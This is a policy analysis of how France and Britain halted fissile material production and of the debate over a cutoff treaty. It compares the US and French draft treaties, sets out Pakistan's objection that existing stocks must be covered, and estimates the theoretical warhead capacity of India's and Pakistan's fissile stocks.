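If a plant is only shut down, other governments have to judge whether its owner will restart it. The United States kept K-Reactor on standby for several years. Britain's plutonium reactors, four at Calder Hall and four at Chapelcross, did not need to stop because they also generated electricity, and Britain had long kept them available for defence. To make weapon-grade plutonium again, the operators would mainly have had to take the fuel out earlier.

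France cannot restart Pierrelatte because the plant's barriers are now crushed and set in concrete. To make highly enriched uranium again, it would have to build another plant or convert a civilian one. Pierrelatte took seven years from the start of construction to its first highly enriched uranium. A modern centrifuge plant might take less time, but other governments would still have some chance of noticing it.

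The cost of dismantling is weaker evidence of France's commitment than the delay, because France would have had to clean up the radioactive plants eventually, whatever it decided about weapons. UP1, by far the most expensive, had also served civilian customers. France also kept its civilian enrichment and reprocessing industries and its existing weapons material, which it can reuse in the larger arsenal it now plans.

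### What visitors saw

France invited representatives of more than 40 member states of the Conference on Disarmament to the sites on 16 September 2008. Non-governmental experts followed on 16 March 2009 and foreign journalists on 3 July. According to a second panel by CEA (2026), France wanted to encourage other nuclear-armed states to do the same. France also opened the Albion plateau, where it had once deployed land-based missiles.

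Kanazaki, who visited shortly before the July tour, described walking through the low-enrichment building at Pierrelatte, which was 900 metres long and nearly empty apart from stacks of white bags. At Marcoule she saw a reactor 20 metres across and 34 metres long. The French did not allow photographs inside, and an official explained that even the layout of enrichment equipment could help others copy the technology. They also kept her away from another reactor at Marcoule, which she reported was thought to be identical to the one Israel used for its weapons programme.

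A visit like this can establish that a particular building no longer contains working equipment and so can't be used to enrich uranium. But the building Kanazaki saw had enriched uranium only to 2–3%, and she did not describe the units that had made HEU. She also could not tell from an empty building when it had stopped operating. She gave 1996 as the year the low-enrichment unit stopped, while Behar and colleagues, who worked for its owner and operator, give 1982.

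Visitors also could not learn how much material the plants had produced or whether France had other plants elsewhere. Asked why production had ended, an official said France had enough, "though I can't say how much we have". The hosts chose which rooms visitors saw and when, whereas inspectors would need the right to take measurements and return.

### How the two halts compare

Both declarations were public. Hurd announced only that Britain had ended production, while France announced a moratorium and a plan for its plants. Both countries kept the option of making new warheads from old material. At the 1995 conference Germany proposed banning this reuse, but Britain rejected the idea, arguing that recycling helped it keep its stock to a minimum.

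Britain also dismantled some equipment. By 2006 it was decommissioning the old diffusion plant at Capenhurst and diluting the HEU recovered from it, according to World Nuclear News' *UK stocks of U and Pu reported*. Unlike France, though, Britain did not set out to dismantle everything. In 2000 Chapelcross was still producing tritium for British warheads, and Sellafield was still reprocessing fuel.

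Britain gave outsiders more regular access than France did. After 1995 the government put the Calder Hall reactors under Euratom safeguards and opened them to IAEA inspection. Chapelcross stayed closed to inspectors, although its spent fuel came under safeguards when it reached Sellafield. These inspectors had some chance of detecting a return to weapons production, unlike the diplomats and journalists at Marcoule. Britain also gave a figure for its military stock that others could compare with later declarations, which France has never done.

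## The case for banning new production and leaving stocks for later

After halting their own production, the United States in 2006 and France in 2015 drafted treaties that would ban new production everywhere but leave existing weapons stocks alone. In May 2025, Britain joined 22 other states and the European Union in asking for negotiations to begin at once. Their joint paper, *Towards a treaty banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons* (2025), went to the Preparatory Committee for the 2026 NPT review conference. The previous year's version, *Towards a fissile material cut-off treaty* (2024), had only eight national sponsors, not including Britain.

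### Why production should come first

The 2025 paper calls an end to production "one of the most documented and actionable priorities" on the way to a world without nuclear weapons. Governments already have agreed terms of reference in the 1995 Shannon mandate, named after the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon. Two expert groups have since worked through what a treaty might contain, and negotiators could start from the American and French drafts.

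All this preparation has not led to negotiations, as the treaty's supporters admit. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative is a group of twelve states that includes Australia, Germany, Japan, Mexico and Nigeria. Its *Fissile material cut-off treaty* (2025) also calls for negotiations to start immediately, but expresses grave concern about the "dim prospects" in Geneva.

Supporters also argue that reductions can't last without a cap on production. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior US State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament in 2014 that a cutoff was "an essential prerequisite for global nuclear disarmament", according to NTI. A French diplomat described it that year as "a quantitative limit to the development of arsenals". A country that dismantles warheads but keeps producing fissile material can replace what it gives up, so its rivals have less reason to make cuts.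 This argument is strongest for countries with small, growing stocks. Russia and the United States could rebuild their arsenals from existing stocks, which is why critics want a ban to cover those too.

A treaty could also cover India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT. According to NTI, many regard inspections there as crucial because they would bring these states legally into the non-proliferation system.

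The most direct argument for leaving stocks out is that states could not agree on anything else. Ford (2007) gave this as the American government's judgment in *The United States and the Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty*, when he was its special representative for non-proliferation. He did not explain why, but secrecy is one likely reason. A treaty that limited stocks would presumably require every party to publish figures for its military material, as only the United States and Britain have done.

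Ford also stressed that stocks could shrink without a treaty. The United States had declared about 174 tonnes of HEU and 52 tonnes of plutonium surplus, and in 2005 it said it would withdraw another 200 tonnes of HEU from use in warheads. On this view, a production ban need not wait for agreement on stocks, because states can reduce their own stocks separately. But such reductions depend on each state remaining willing to make them.

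### What the two drafts would require

The United States' *Draft Treaty on the Cessation of Production of Fissile Material* (2006) has eight short articles. Stephen Rademaker, the State Department official who presented the draft, wanted the Conference to complete a treaty within four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Unveils Draft Fissile Material Treaty*. France's draft, the *Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material for Nuclear Weapons* (2015), has 17 articles and leaves the detailed inspection rules to an annex and a protocol that negotiators would still have to write.

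| Clause | United States, 2006 | France, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Uranium with at least 20% U-235 or U-233; plutonium, unless at least 80% is plutonium-238 | The same, but only separated plutonium |
| Ban | No production for weapons; no use of newly produced material in weapons | The same, plus a duty to close weapons-material plants and dismantle them where possible, or convert them to civilian use |
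| Stocks | No effect | Owners must declare civilian stocks and accept inspection; they may choose to declare surplus weapons material |
| Naval fuel | Production may continue, without inspection | Production may continue, with checks under a separate protocol |
| Verification | Each party's own intelligence, consultations, and appeal to the UN Security Council | Declarations and inspections by a new organisation that works with the IAEA |
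| Entry into force | After the five NPT nuclear-weapon states ratify | The same |
| Duration | 15 years; extension needs consensus | Unlimited |
| Withdrawal | Three months' notice | 180 days' notice, a report on compliance and a special conference |

The basic ban is almost identical in the two texts, and it goes further than the American declaration of 1992, in which President Bush promised only not to produce material for explosives. Under either text, a party also could not put plutonium produced after joining into warheads, even if it had originally made the plutonium for civilian purposes.

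Under the American draft, work on older material does not count as production as long as the total amount of plutonium, U-233 or U-235 stays the same. Read literally, this would allow a state to recycle old warheads, or to blend old plutonium to make more of it weapon-grade, as the United States did at Savannah River in the 1980s. It also seems to allow further enrichment of old HEU.

France would bring some existing material under inspection. Britain and France alone have about 200 tonnes of civilian plutonium between them, and both would have to declare it. But a state could keep all its weapons material out of the system by not declaring any of it surplus. If it did declare some surplus, it could never return that material to weapons.

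The drafts differ most on verification. The Bush administration argued in its *White Paper on a Fissile Material Cutoff Treaty* (2006) that even extensive and costly inspections would not give it high confidence that others were complying. The negotiating mandate proposed by the US therefore left out the words "internationally and effectively verifiable", as Reaching Critical Will (2006), a disarmament group that follows the Conference, pointed out. The 1993 UN resolution had included them.

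Under the French draft, each party would have 60 days to list its enrichment and reprocessing plants, including closed and dismantled ones. Only plants above a certain capacity would count, and France left the thresholds for negotiators to set. Any party that suspected a violation could request a challenge inspection on another party's territory. The organisation's head could refuse only by showing that the request was abusive or frivolous. States that already accept full IAEA safeguards and the additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, could avoid extra checks.

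Naval fuel is a weak point in this system. In its commentary on the draft treaty, *French draft for a Treaty Banning the Production of Fissile Material* (2015), France says that checks are essential to prevent states from using naval fuel production to get around the ban, but accepts that the naval protocol might come after the treaty takes effect. Until the protocol is in place, a party could produce HEU for submarines with no agreed way for others to check where it went. France also says that former weapons plants could switch to permitted military work, although the draft treaty itself mentions only civilian use.

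The entry-into-force clauses weaken the claim that a treaty would bind states outside the NPT. China could keep either treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea could not, but they could stay outside the treaty and continue producing fissile material.

The American draft would limit the ban to 15 years, and any party could then end it by refusing an extension. The French draft would be permanent and harder to leave. A departing state would remain responsible for earlier violations. Any nuclear equipment or material it had received from others that could serve a weapons programme would have to stay in civilian use under IAEA safeguards.

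### Which material to ban

Both governments would ban the production of uranium enriched to 20% or more and nearly all separated plutonium. The ban would not cover plutonium still in spent fuel or tritium. France says it followed the IAEA's definitions of material that can be used directly in weapons and wanted to keep inspection costs reasonable.

A ban with definitions this broad has to depend on what the material is for, because states also use HEU to fuel ships and separated plutonium in reactor fuel. A UN Group of Governmental Experts that reported on a possible treaty in 2015 treated scope, definitions and verification as closely connected for similar reasons.

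In *A Simple Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty* (2025), Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, proposes covering only weapon-grade plutonium and weapon-grade HEU. He argues that this would simplify verification and take account of the current positions of some important nuclear states. Most civilian material and most naval fuel production would fall outside the treaty. If the ban applied regardless of purpose, inspectors who found newly made weapon-grade material would not have to determine why it was made.

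The narrower definition would exempt a lot of material that can be used in weapons, including plutonium from power reactors. A state could stockpile material just below weapon grade without breaking the treaty. India already has about 11 tonnes of plutonium outside its weapons stock, roughly 15 times as much as the stock contains. Under a weapon-grade ban, it could keep separating plutonium from power reactor fuel without inspectors counting it, so the treaty would do little to reassure Pakistan.

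American naval fuel raises the opposite problem. If the planned new supply is as highly enriched as most of the HEU that Portsmouth made for reactors after 1964, a weapon-grade ban would cover it unless negotiators made an exception. That exception would require checks that the fuel stayed in the navy, which would make the treaty somewhat less simple.

### Why supporters also want halts now

A government can declare a halt without waiting for the Conference on Disarmament. The 2025 paper to the NPT Preparatory Committee asks "all States concerned" to do so immediately, which would include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as well as China. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative addresses only the NPT nuclear-weapon states that have not yet declared a halt, which in practice means only China.

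The group repeated its request in *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026). That conference ended in May 2026 without adopting a final document, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

These governments see halts as a step towards a treaty. The joint paper argues that halts show international support for ending production and give some substance to the nuclear powers' promise to disarm. Ford made a similar case in 2007, when he said the United States wanted to make such halts legally binding and extend them to as many states as possible.

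It is reasonable to worry that halts have the opposite effect. A government that declares one gets diplomatic credit without accepting inspectors, and may then feel less pressure to negotiate. All four states had declared halts by 1996, and thirty years later negotiations still haven't begun. The joint paper's sponsors seem aware of the risk. They write that any weakening of earlier NPT commitments on production "would be highly concerning", and ask states to dismantle or convert their weapons-material plants as well as stop using them.

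The timing alone does not show that the halts caused the delay. The United States and France wrote their drafts after they had stopped producing, and Britain co-sponsored the joint paper 30 years after announcing its halt. A state that has already stopped has good reason to want its rivals bound too. But the halts may have influenced what these states were willing to offer. The treaty in the American draft would have lasted 15 years, without inspections, and required little more of the United States than it was already doing.

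### Whether stocks can come up in the talks

Supporters of a treaty disagree about how firmly to exclude existing stocks. The Shannon mandate "does not preclude any delegation from raising" past production or the management of existing material, as quoted by NTI, but it doesn't commit anyone to including them. The joint paper's sponsors want to negotiate on this basis, so a state can agree to the talks without agreeing to a treaty that covers only new production.

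The differences were already clear on 18 May 2006, when the United States presented its draft at a meeting summarised in UN Geneva's *Conference Continues Discussion on Stockpiles of Fissile Material* (2006). Rademaker said the treaty would not affect existing stocks. Britain welcomed the draft but thought the American mandate ruled nothing in or out. Germany said limiting stocks worldwide was important. Brazil wanted the treaty to address them, and Nigeria wanted it to cover past production and stockpiles too. Nigeria later sponsored both the joint paper and the twelve-state paper of 2025. Brazil belongs to the Friends of the Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty, which Japan launched in 2024, according to the United Nations' *The Friends of Fissile Material Cut-off Treaty (FMCT) Ministerial Meeting* (2025).

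Japan suggested a compromise at the 2006 meeting that would let states keep their weapons stocks but not transfer them to another country or return surplus material to weapons. Surplus material would also come under verification. The ban on transfers would have mattered to Britain, which had received HEU from the United States and might need more. Neither draft treaty includes that ban. France adopted something close to Japan's proposals on surplus material, but only for material that the owner volunteers.

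Neither draft commits its parties to discuss weapons stocks later. The French text provides for a review every ten years, and a majority of parties could call a conference to consider an amendment, but a single vote against the amendment would defeat it. Any state with a large stock could therefore keep it out of the treaty permanently.

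## The case that a ban must cover existing stocks: Pakistan's objection

Pakistan refuses to negotiate a treaty that does not cover existing stocks. It says such a treaty would lock in India's larger holdings, and it has used the Conference on Disarmament's consensus rule to keep talks from starting. India's holdings are larger only if they include about 11 tonnes of plutonium from its power reactors, which India keeps outside inspection but apparently intends as reactor fuel. With that plutonium included, India has enough material for three times as many warheads as Pakistan, but without it Pakistan has enough for nearly three times as many as India.

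### Pakistan's argument

In November 2025 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted on its annual resolution about the Conference. Pakistan supported the resolution as a whole but voted against a paragraph asking the Conference to bear in mind its 2009 programme of work, which centred on a production ban. Pakistan said that a treaty ending only future production would "perpetuate asymmetries" and contribute nothing to disarmament, and that the treaty's main advocates were the few states for which it would be "cost-free".

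The resolution has mentioned the 2009 programme since 2011. In earlier years Pakistan stated its reservations but joined the consensus, so the vote suggests its position has hardened. Pakistan also said that the Shannon mandate, which lets any state raise the subject of stocks during negotiations, had "outlived its utility".

Pakistan had already rejected that arrangement in June 2014. Its ambassador in Geneva, Zamir Akram, said the mandate itself must include stocks, "upfront without any ambiguity", according to IPFM's *Pakistan outlines scope for FMCT* (2014). Otherwise, he said, a treaty would "freeze the discriminatory status quo" and put Pakistan at "a permanent disadvantage".

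Pakistan makes this argument most fully in *Elements of a Fissile Material Treaty (FMT)* (2015), a working paper for the Conference. The paper starts from the principle that disarmament must not reduce any state's security. Pakistan argues that the states keenest on a cutoff would lose nothing from a production ban, because they have already stopped producing and hold far more material than they need. The same ban would be a direct security problem for Pakistan, which faces a rival with larger stocks. One of Pakistan's ambassadors, quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, also said one had to presume that fissile material would become weapons over time.

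The "cost-free" charge is largely fair. Neither the American nor the French draft would make any state give up weapons material, though the French one would open civilian stocks to inspectors. But Pakistan exaggerates the quantities when it writes of "thousands of tons" of weapon-grade material, since the world's total stock, including civilian material, is about 1,810 tonnes.

### The suppliers' exemption for India

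The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 48 member governments in 2014, coordinates rules for nuclear exports. Its members normally supply only the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT and countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India does not accept such inspection, but the group exempted it on 6 September 2008, after India reached a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. The group kept its restrictions on Pakistan.

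Pakistan presents this as a reason for its refusal as well as a trade grievance. A working paper published by the United Nations, apparently written by Pakistan, accuses nuclear powers of making exceptions for commercial reasons and calls it "unrealistic" to expect Pakistan to agree to cutoff talks in these circumstances.

India had to separate its civilian and military nuclear facilities. The Pakistani analyst Mansoor Ahmed, in his Harvard paper *India's Nuclear Exceptionalism* (2017), says this produced three groups: civilian facilities under inspection, civilian facilities outside it, and military facilities. Eight Indian-built power reactors, nearly all the plants that produce fissile material, and the programme to build breeder reactors stayed outside inspection. Breeder reactors can produce more plutonium than they consume. Anil Kakodkar, who then headed India's Department of Atomic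 Energy, said the breeder programme "just cannot be put on the civilian list", citing both energy security and the nuclear deterrent.

Critics of the exemption say it indirectly helps India's weapons programme. India can now fuel its inspected reactors with imported uranium, so it can use more of its own elsewhere, including in weapons plants. An article in Global Security Review makes the same point about Canadian uranium, which Canada will supply only for inspected civilian reactors.

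Imports probably free India's own uranium for other uses. Before the exemption, India was complaining of shortages for its power programme, and each tonne it buys for an inspected reactor replaces one it would otherwise have to mine. The evidence that India has put the freed uranium into weapons is much weaker. Ahmed attributes that claim to critics, and neither he nor Global Security Review traces any uranium from a mine to a weapons plant.

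India's weapons plutonium also shows no obvious surge. India made its weapon-grade plutonium in two reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, and closed CIRUS in 2010, two years after the exemption. Dhruva produces 20–25 kg a year, according to Global Security Review. More uranium would not raise that output much unless a shortage had been limiting it. IPFM's estimate of the weapon-grade stock rose from 0.57 tonnes in 2014 to 0.73 tonnes at the start of 2025, an average of about 15 kg a year.

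Other Indian stocks have grown faster. Over the same period, the estimate for plutonium from uninspected power reactors rose from 5 tonnes to 11, and the estimate for naval HEU rose from 2.7 tonnes to 6.1. Uranium freed by imports could have contributed to both. But according to Ahmed, India also discovered a very large uranium deposit in 2011, so the increases don't prove that imports caused them. The exemption has probably made it easier for India to expand its weapons programme, but there's little sign so far that India has used the uranium it saved to do so.

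### How many warheads the two stocks could supply

Pakistan and India hold different materials, so comparing their stocks by weight alone would mislead. Pakistan's HEU is weapon-grade, while India's is enriched to perhaps 30–45% for submarine reactors, and most of India's plutonium comes from power reactors. One way to compare the stocks is to convert each into the number of warheads it could supply in theory.

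The calculation below assumes 15 kg of weapon-grade HEU per warhead, the lower figure used in *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). For plutonium, it uses Ahmed's 2014 assumptions of 4 kg of weapon-grade material or 8 kg of reactor-grade material, which comes from power reactor fuel. The stocks are IPFM's estimates for the start of 2025, from its tables in Kristensen and Korda.

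Pakistan's yearly production is the difference between those estimates and the ones for a year earlier on the Pakistan page of IPFM's *Countries*. HEU rose from 5.3 to 5.5 tonnes and plutonium from 0.58 to 0.62 tonnes. Rounding and revised estimates can distort a one-year difference, but the average yearly increases since 2014 are almost the same. In the calculation, India's weapon-grade plutonium grows by 25 kg a year, the upper figure for the Dhruva reactor. Its reactor-grade plutonium grows by 1.1 tonnes a year, the increase from the 9.9 tonnes listed for the start of 2024 on the India page of IPFM's *Countries*.

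| | Pakistan | India, weapon-grade plutonium only | India, reactor-grade plutonium included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start of 2025 | 5.5 tonnes of HEU and 0.62 of plutonium | 0.73 tonnes | 11.73 tonnes |
| Added each year | 200 kg of HEU and 40 kg of plutonium | 25 kg | 1,125 kg |
| Warheads if both stopped at the start of 2025 | 522 | 183 | 1,558 |
| Warheads if both stopped ten years later | 755 | 245 | 2,995 |

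*Theoretical maximums. The warhead figures are unrounded so that readers can follow the arithmetic, but the underlying estimates are much less precise.*

If both countries had stopped producing fissile material at the start of 2025, Pakistan would have had 2.9 times as much usable material as India, not counting reactor-grade plutonium. If they stopped at the start of 2035, Pakistan would have 3.1 times as much. If reactor-grade plutonium is counted, India would instead have 3.0 times as much as Pakistan in 2025 and 4.0 times as much in 2035.

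The production rate for Pakistan looks reasonable. It implies enough new material for about 23 warheads a year, which is within the range of 14 to 27 in NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. The figure for India, 1.1 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium a year, may be too high, because the average since 2014 is closer to 0.6 tonnes. At that rate, India's lead in 2035 would be about 3.1 to one, almost the same as today.

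The reversal doesn't depend on the central estimates. If Pakistan's stocks are at the bottom of their uncertainty ranges and India's weapon-grade plutonium is at the top, Pakistan still leads by the narrow count, with enough for about 360 warheads against 225. The estimate for India's reactor-grade plutonium ranges from 5 to 17 tonnes, but even 5 tonnes would put India ahead of the central estimate for Pakistan by about 1.5 to one. To draw level, India would need to use only 2.7 tonnes of its reactor-grade plutonium in weapons, a quarter of the central estimate for that stock.

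India's naval HEU matters less. If India enriched all 6.1 tonnes further, to 90%, it would have at most 2 tonnes, enough for about 135 warheads. India would still be well behind Pakistan with that and its weapon-grade plutonium combined.

Expansion in India could change the ten-year figures. India reportedly plans another production reactor of Dhruva's size. Ahmed also cites an estimate by Robert Kelley, a nuclear specialist writing for Jane's, that an enlarged enrichment plant near Mysore could make 160 kg of weapon-grade HEU a year beyond what the submarines need. If both operated for all ten years, India would have enough weapon-grade material for about 415 warheads in 2035, while Pakistan would have enough for 755. The enrichment plant has so far fallen short of the projections. Kelley assumed a capacity of 126,000 separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment capacity) a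 year, but IPFM's tables in Kristensen and Korda list 17,000–31,000 in 2025.

The growth in reprocessing that Ahmed projected has not happened so far either. He calculated that India might be able to separate 7.3 tonnes of plutonium a year by 2028 if it expanded its reprocessing capacity from 350 to almost 2,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, but noted that India had missed similar targets before. The plants listed in IPFM's tables for 2025 still have a combined capacity of 350 tonnes a year.

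India's first large breeder reactor is harder to allow for. India announced in March 2024 that it had begun loading fuel. The reactor will use up some of the reactor-grade plutonium but could also produce weapon-grade plutonium if India chose to operate it that way.

### Material is not the same as warheads

Both countries have built far fewer warheads than their material might allow. Kristensen and Korda estimate that India had 190 warheads in January 2026 and Pakistan 170. India's weapon-grade plutonium could supply about that many, at slightly less than 4 kg per warhead. Pakistan has enough material for about three times its present arsenal.

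Kristensen and colleagues warn that calculations based on fissile material alone tend to overestimate the number of warheads. By their method, Pakistan's stocks at the beginning of 2024 could have supplied 308 to 569 warheads. But Pakistan probably keeps some material in reserve and doesn't have enough launchers for several hundred warheads. Kristensen and colleagues expect the arsenal to reach perhaps 200 warheads by the late 2020s and then level off, unless India significantly expands its nuclear or conventional forces.

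A production halt would therefore leave Pakistan with more than enough material for the arsenal these researchers expect it to have. Pakistan's fear of a permanent disadvantage makes sense only if India might later build hundreds of warheads from plutonium that it now classes as fuel.

### Whether reactor-grade plutonium should count

Ahmed thinks Pakistan has to plan for everything India could use. Reactor-grade plutonium works in weapons, and India has designated its stock "strategic" and kept inspectors away from it. He would even count plutonium still in spent fuel. He accepts that India may choose to use only weapon-grade plutonium, but its uninspected stock gives it the option of using more.

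Whitfield (2016) shows in *Fuzzy Math on Indian Nuclear Weapons* how much this approach can inflate warhead estimates. In September 2015 *Dawn* reported that India had material for more than 2,000 warheads. She traced the claim to Ahmed's 2014 assessment, which came to 2,165, including 1,875 from 15 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium. Ahmed told her that only 5 of the 15 tonnes had been separated from spent fuel. The total fell to 844 with his lower figure for separated plutonium, and to 219 without any reactor-grade plutonium. Allowing for naval fuel, nuclear tests and process losses lowered it further, towards 100.

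Estimates differed even for the separated material. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015), an American research group, estimated 2.9 tonnes at the end of 2014, while IPFM estimated 5 tonnes.

Whitfield, who worked at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also doubted that India would want to use the material in weapons. Weapons need more plutonium if it is reactor-grade, and they are more likely to produce a much smaller explosion than intended. India wanted the plutonium for its breeder reactor and had struggled to separate enough. Its leaders valued their reputation for nuclear restraint and cared more about whether their weapons could survive an attack than about having a great many. IPFM likewise doesn't count the stock as directly available for weapons, because India uses it in breeder fuel.

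Whitfield's account better predicts what India is likely to do now, but Pakistan has a stronger case about what a treaty should allow. Under the American draft, India could legally put its old reactor-grade plutonium into warheads. Because the draft would ban new production for weapons, that plutonium would also become India's main source of material for a larger arsenal, so India's present reasons for leaving it alone would be less reassuring.

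The argument doesn't extend to plutonium still in spent fuel. Under both the American and French drafts, plutonium that India separated after joining would count as new production, which India could not use in weapons, so a treaty covering only new production would keep it out of weapons if India complied. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Indian spent fuel contained 31.9 tonnes of plutonium in 2014, far more than India has separated.

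### Egypt and Cuba want stocks covered too

States with no nuclear weapons make a similar argument, so Pakistan's rivalry with India can't fully explain it. At the United Nations on 3 November, Cuba and Egypt both objected to a ban limited to production, according to an automatic transcript of the session, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

Cuba and Egypt both raised existing stocks when explaining their votes on a decision to keep the treaty on the General Assembly's agenda. Cuba abstained and called a production-only ban "insufficient" because existing stocks would remain uncontrolled and could still be used in new or modernised weapons. It did not want "another selective non-proliferation treaty". Egypt voted in favour but said that the treaty must cover existing stocks to be balanced, effective and credible. It asked for "a fissile material treaty and not a fissile material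 cut off treaty".

Both countries gave up making nuclear weapons under the NPT, so holding out doesn't gain them time to build any. They object that a cutoff would mainly extend to the nuclear-armed states a ban that everyone else accepted long ago, while letting those states keep the material they had already made. The size of the Russian and American stocks gives this complaint some weight. Egypt also has a regional reason to care, because a production-only treaty would not affect the 0.9 tonnes of plutonium that Israel is thought to have. Egypt did not mention Israel when explaining this vote, though.

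Cuba wants the Conference to negotiate "without delay" a treaty covering both production and stocks, and Egypt, which also wants stocks included, voted to keep the subject on the agenda. Pakistan, by contrast, will not let negotiations begin until others accept its condition. Other states that want stocks included have been even more flexible. Nigeria, for example, co-sponsored the 2025 call for immediate talks.

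### What delay has done to the balance

Supporters of a cutoff can reply that refusing to negotiate also lets India keep producing. By Pakistan's own way of counting, India's theoretical lead would grow from about 1,040 warheads in 2025 to 2,240 in 2035 if production continued at the assumed rates. India's estimated stock of reactor-grade plutonium has more than doubled since Akram's statements in 2014. A production-only ban at that time would have left India with its 5 tonnes but barred it from using any plutonium separated since then in weapons.

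Pakistan has also increased its stocks and production capacity. IPFM estimates that it had 0.17 tonnes of weapons plutonium in 2014, when India had more than three times as much. Pakistan now has an estimated 0.62 tonnes, and India has about 1.2 times as much. Pakistan's HEU stock grew from 3.1 to 5.5 tonnes over the same period. Its third production reactor started in 2013, and a fourth was under construction in 2014. All four now operate, and a second reprocessing plant is starting up.

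| | 2014 | Start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, weapons plutonium | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| India, weapons plutonium | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Pakistan, weapon-grade HEU | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| India, HEU for naval fuel | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| India, uninspected reactor-grade plutonium | 5 | 11 |

*Tonnes, from IPFM's estimates. Some of the change may come from revised estimates rather than production.*

Pakistan has clearly benefited from the delay in the one category of material that both countries certainly use for weapons. By the narrow count, it could stop production now without falling behind. These figures don't show that Pakistan objects merely to buy time, because a government that sincerely feared India's reactor-grade plutonium might also build up its own weapons stock while refusing to freeze the gap in stocks.

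Another reply is that negotiators could settle the question of stocks once talks had begun. The Shannon mandate would let Pakistan propose limits on stocks on the first day. Because the Conference decides by consensus, Pakistan could still block a text that left out such limits, and it would not have to sign any treaty that resulted.

Pakistan's caution is still understandable, because negotiators would probably start from the American or the French draft. Once the other members had agreed on a text, opposing it alone would be harder for Pakistan than blocking the start of talks, so Pakistan has the most leverage before it agrees to begin. It has not rejected negotiations in principle, since it offered in the 2015 paper to help find a new mandate. But it has asked the other side to concede in advance that the treaty will cover existing stocks.

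### Pakistan's own plan for stocks

Pakistan doesn't propose that a treaty should cover all existing material. Its 2015 paper divides the stocks as follows:

- **Material in deployed warheads or stored warhead components.** The treaty would leave this alone, and governments would deal with it in a later convention on nuclear weapons.
- **Other material available for weapons, including reserves.** States would reduce it through "mutual and balanced" cuts, either within a region or worldwide.
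- **Material from retired warheads.** Inspectors would check that it never returned to weapons.
- **Surplus, naval and civilian material.** States could use it only for permitted purposes, under inspection.

The second category includes material from any uninspected plant that the owner has not designated for civilian or permitted military use. India would have to negotiate cuts to its reactor-grade plutonium if it kept the material as a strategic reserve, or admit inspectors if it designated the material as civilian. Either way, it could no longer use the whole stock in weapons.

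Pakistan could protect its stock more easily. Before the treaty took effect, it could make warhead components from any HEU and plutonium not already in that form, and the first category would then exempt them. IPFM suspected in 2014 that Pakistan intended to keep all its material as components. India could do the same with its weapon-grade plutonium, so the plan might encourage both countries to make more components while negotiations continued.

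The exemption would also disappoint Cuba, which objects to leaving any stocks uncontrolled. It is also hard to reconcile with Pakistan's other statements. According to Dawn, Akram told the First Committee that nuclear-weapon states should "eliminate all stocks" through a treaty, and in 2025 Pakistan was still complaining about a failure to dismantle those stocks.

In 2014 Pakistan asked for all material outside warheads and components to go under safeguards at once. IPFM pointed out that this would leave weapons programmes with no working stock and so freeze their arsenals. As a fallback, Pakistan proposed reducing working stocks in stages to the lowest level needed to maintain existing weapons safely. By 2015 these balanced reductions had become its main proposal. Pakistan has not said how many tonnes each country should keep or how long the reductions should take.

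Pakistan also wants the treaty to take effect only after every state that produces fissile material has ratified it. Unlike the terms in the American and French drafts, this condition would prevent the treaty from starting without India. It would also give Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea each a veto.

### Other ways to bring stocks in

A more modest approach would prevent states from putting surplus material back into weapons. Theresa Hitchens, then director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), supported this in her foreword to UNIDIR's *Fissile material negotiations in the Conference on Disarmament*. She wrote that nuclear powers would have more reason to trust that each other's reductions were irreversible, and that other states would see real steps towards disarmament. Japan proposed a similar rule in 2006, and both the French draft and Pakistan's plan include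 one.

Such a rule has a good chance of wide support because each owner decides what to declare surplus. For the same reason, it would do little for Pakistan. IPFM's tables list no weapons material that India or Pakistan has declared surplus, so the rule would not change the balance between them unless they declared some.

Governments could also declare how much fissile material they have before agreeing to reduce it. Pakistan, which has never published its own totals, asks nuclear-armed states for a full, verifiable account that includes any material missing from their records. Such an account would be more useful than a single national total, but small errors could matter a great deal in South Asia. The unexplained surplus of 0.29 tonnes in Britain's plutonium history equals nearly half of Pakistan's plutonium stock.

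A regional agreement could deal more directly with the stocks that worry Pakistan, without waiting for Russia and the United States to reduce theirs. Pakistan's plan allows for such an agreement but gives no figures. India would probably object that its security also depends on China, which a limit covering only India and Pakistan would leave out.

If India put all its reactor-grade plutonium under inspection and promised never to use it in weapons, the main source of Pakistan's complaint would disappear. But Pakistan would then have nearly three times as much usable weapons material as India, and India could demand reductions in return. Pakistan would have to give up about 5.1 of its 5.5 tonnes of HEU to match India's remaining stock, which is enough for 183 warheads.

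## Why China, India and Israel have declared no halt

China, India and Israel have each declined to declare a halt. China supports a treaty and probably stopped making weapons material more than 30 years ago, but it has never said so or promised not to start again. India still produces weapons material and says it wants a treaty rather than a voluntary halt. Israel does not confirm that it has a weapons programme, and it sees little use in a treaty at present.

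### How they voted in 2025

Calls for more states to declare a halt come up regularly at the United Nations. In May 2021, speakers at the Conference on Disarmament asked every state to declare one, according to UN Geneva (2021). In October 2025, the General Assembly's First Committee voted paragraph by paragraph on Japan's annual resolution on nuclear disarmament. To judge from governments' explanations, paragraph 5 dealt with both the cutoff treaty and production halts. Paragraph 6 dealt with civilian plutonium and the worry that states might use civilian plants to make plutonium for weapons.

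| State | Paragraph 5: treaty and halts | Paragraph 6: civilian plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| China | Against | Against |
| India | Abstained | Abstained |
| Israel | Abstained | In favour |
| Pakistan | Against | Abstained |
| Russia | Against | In favour |
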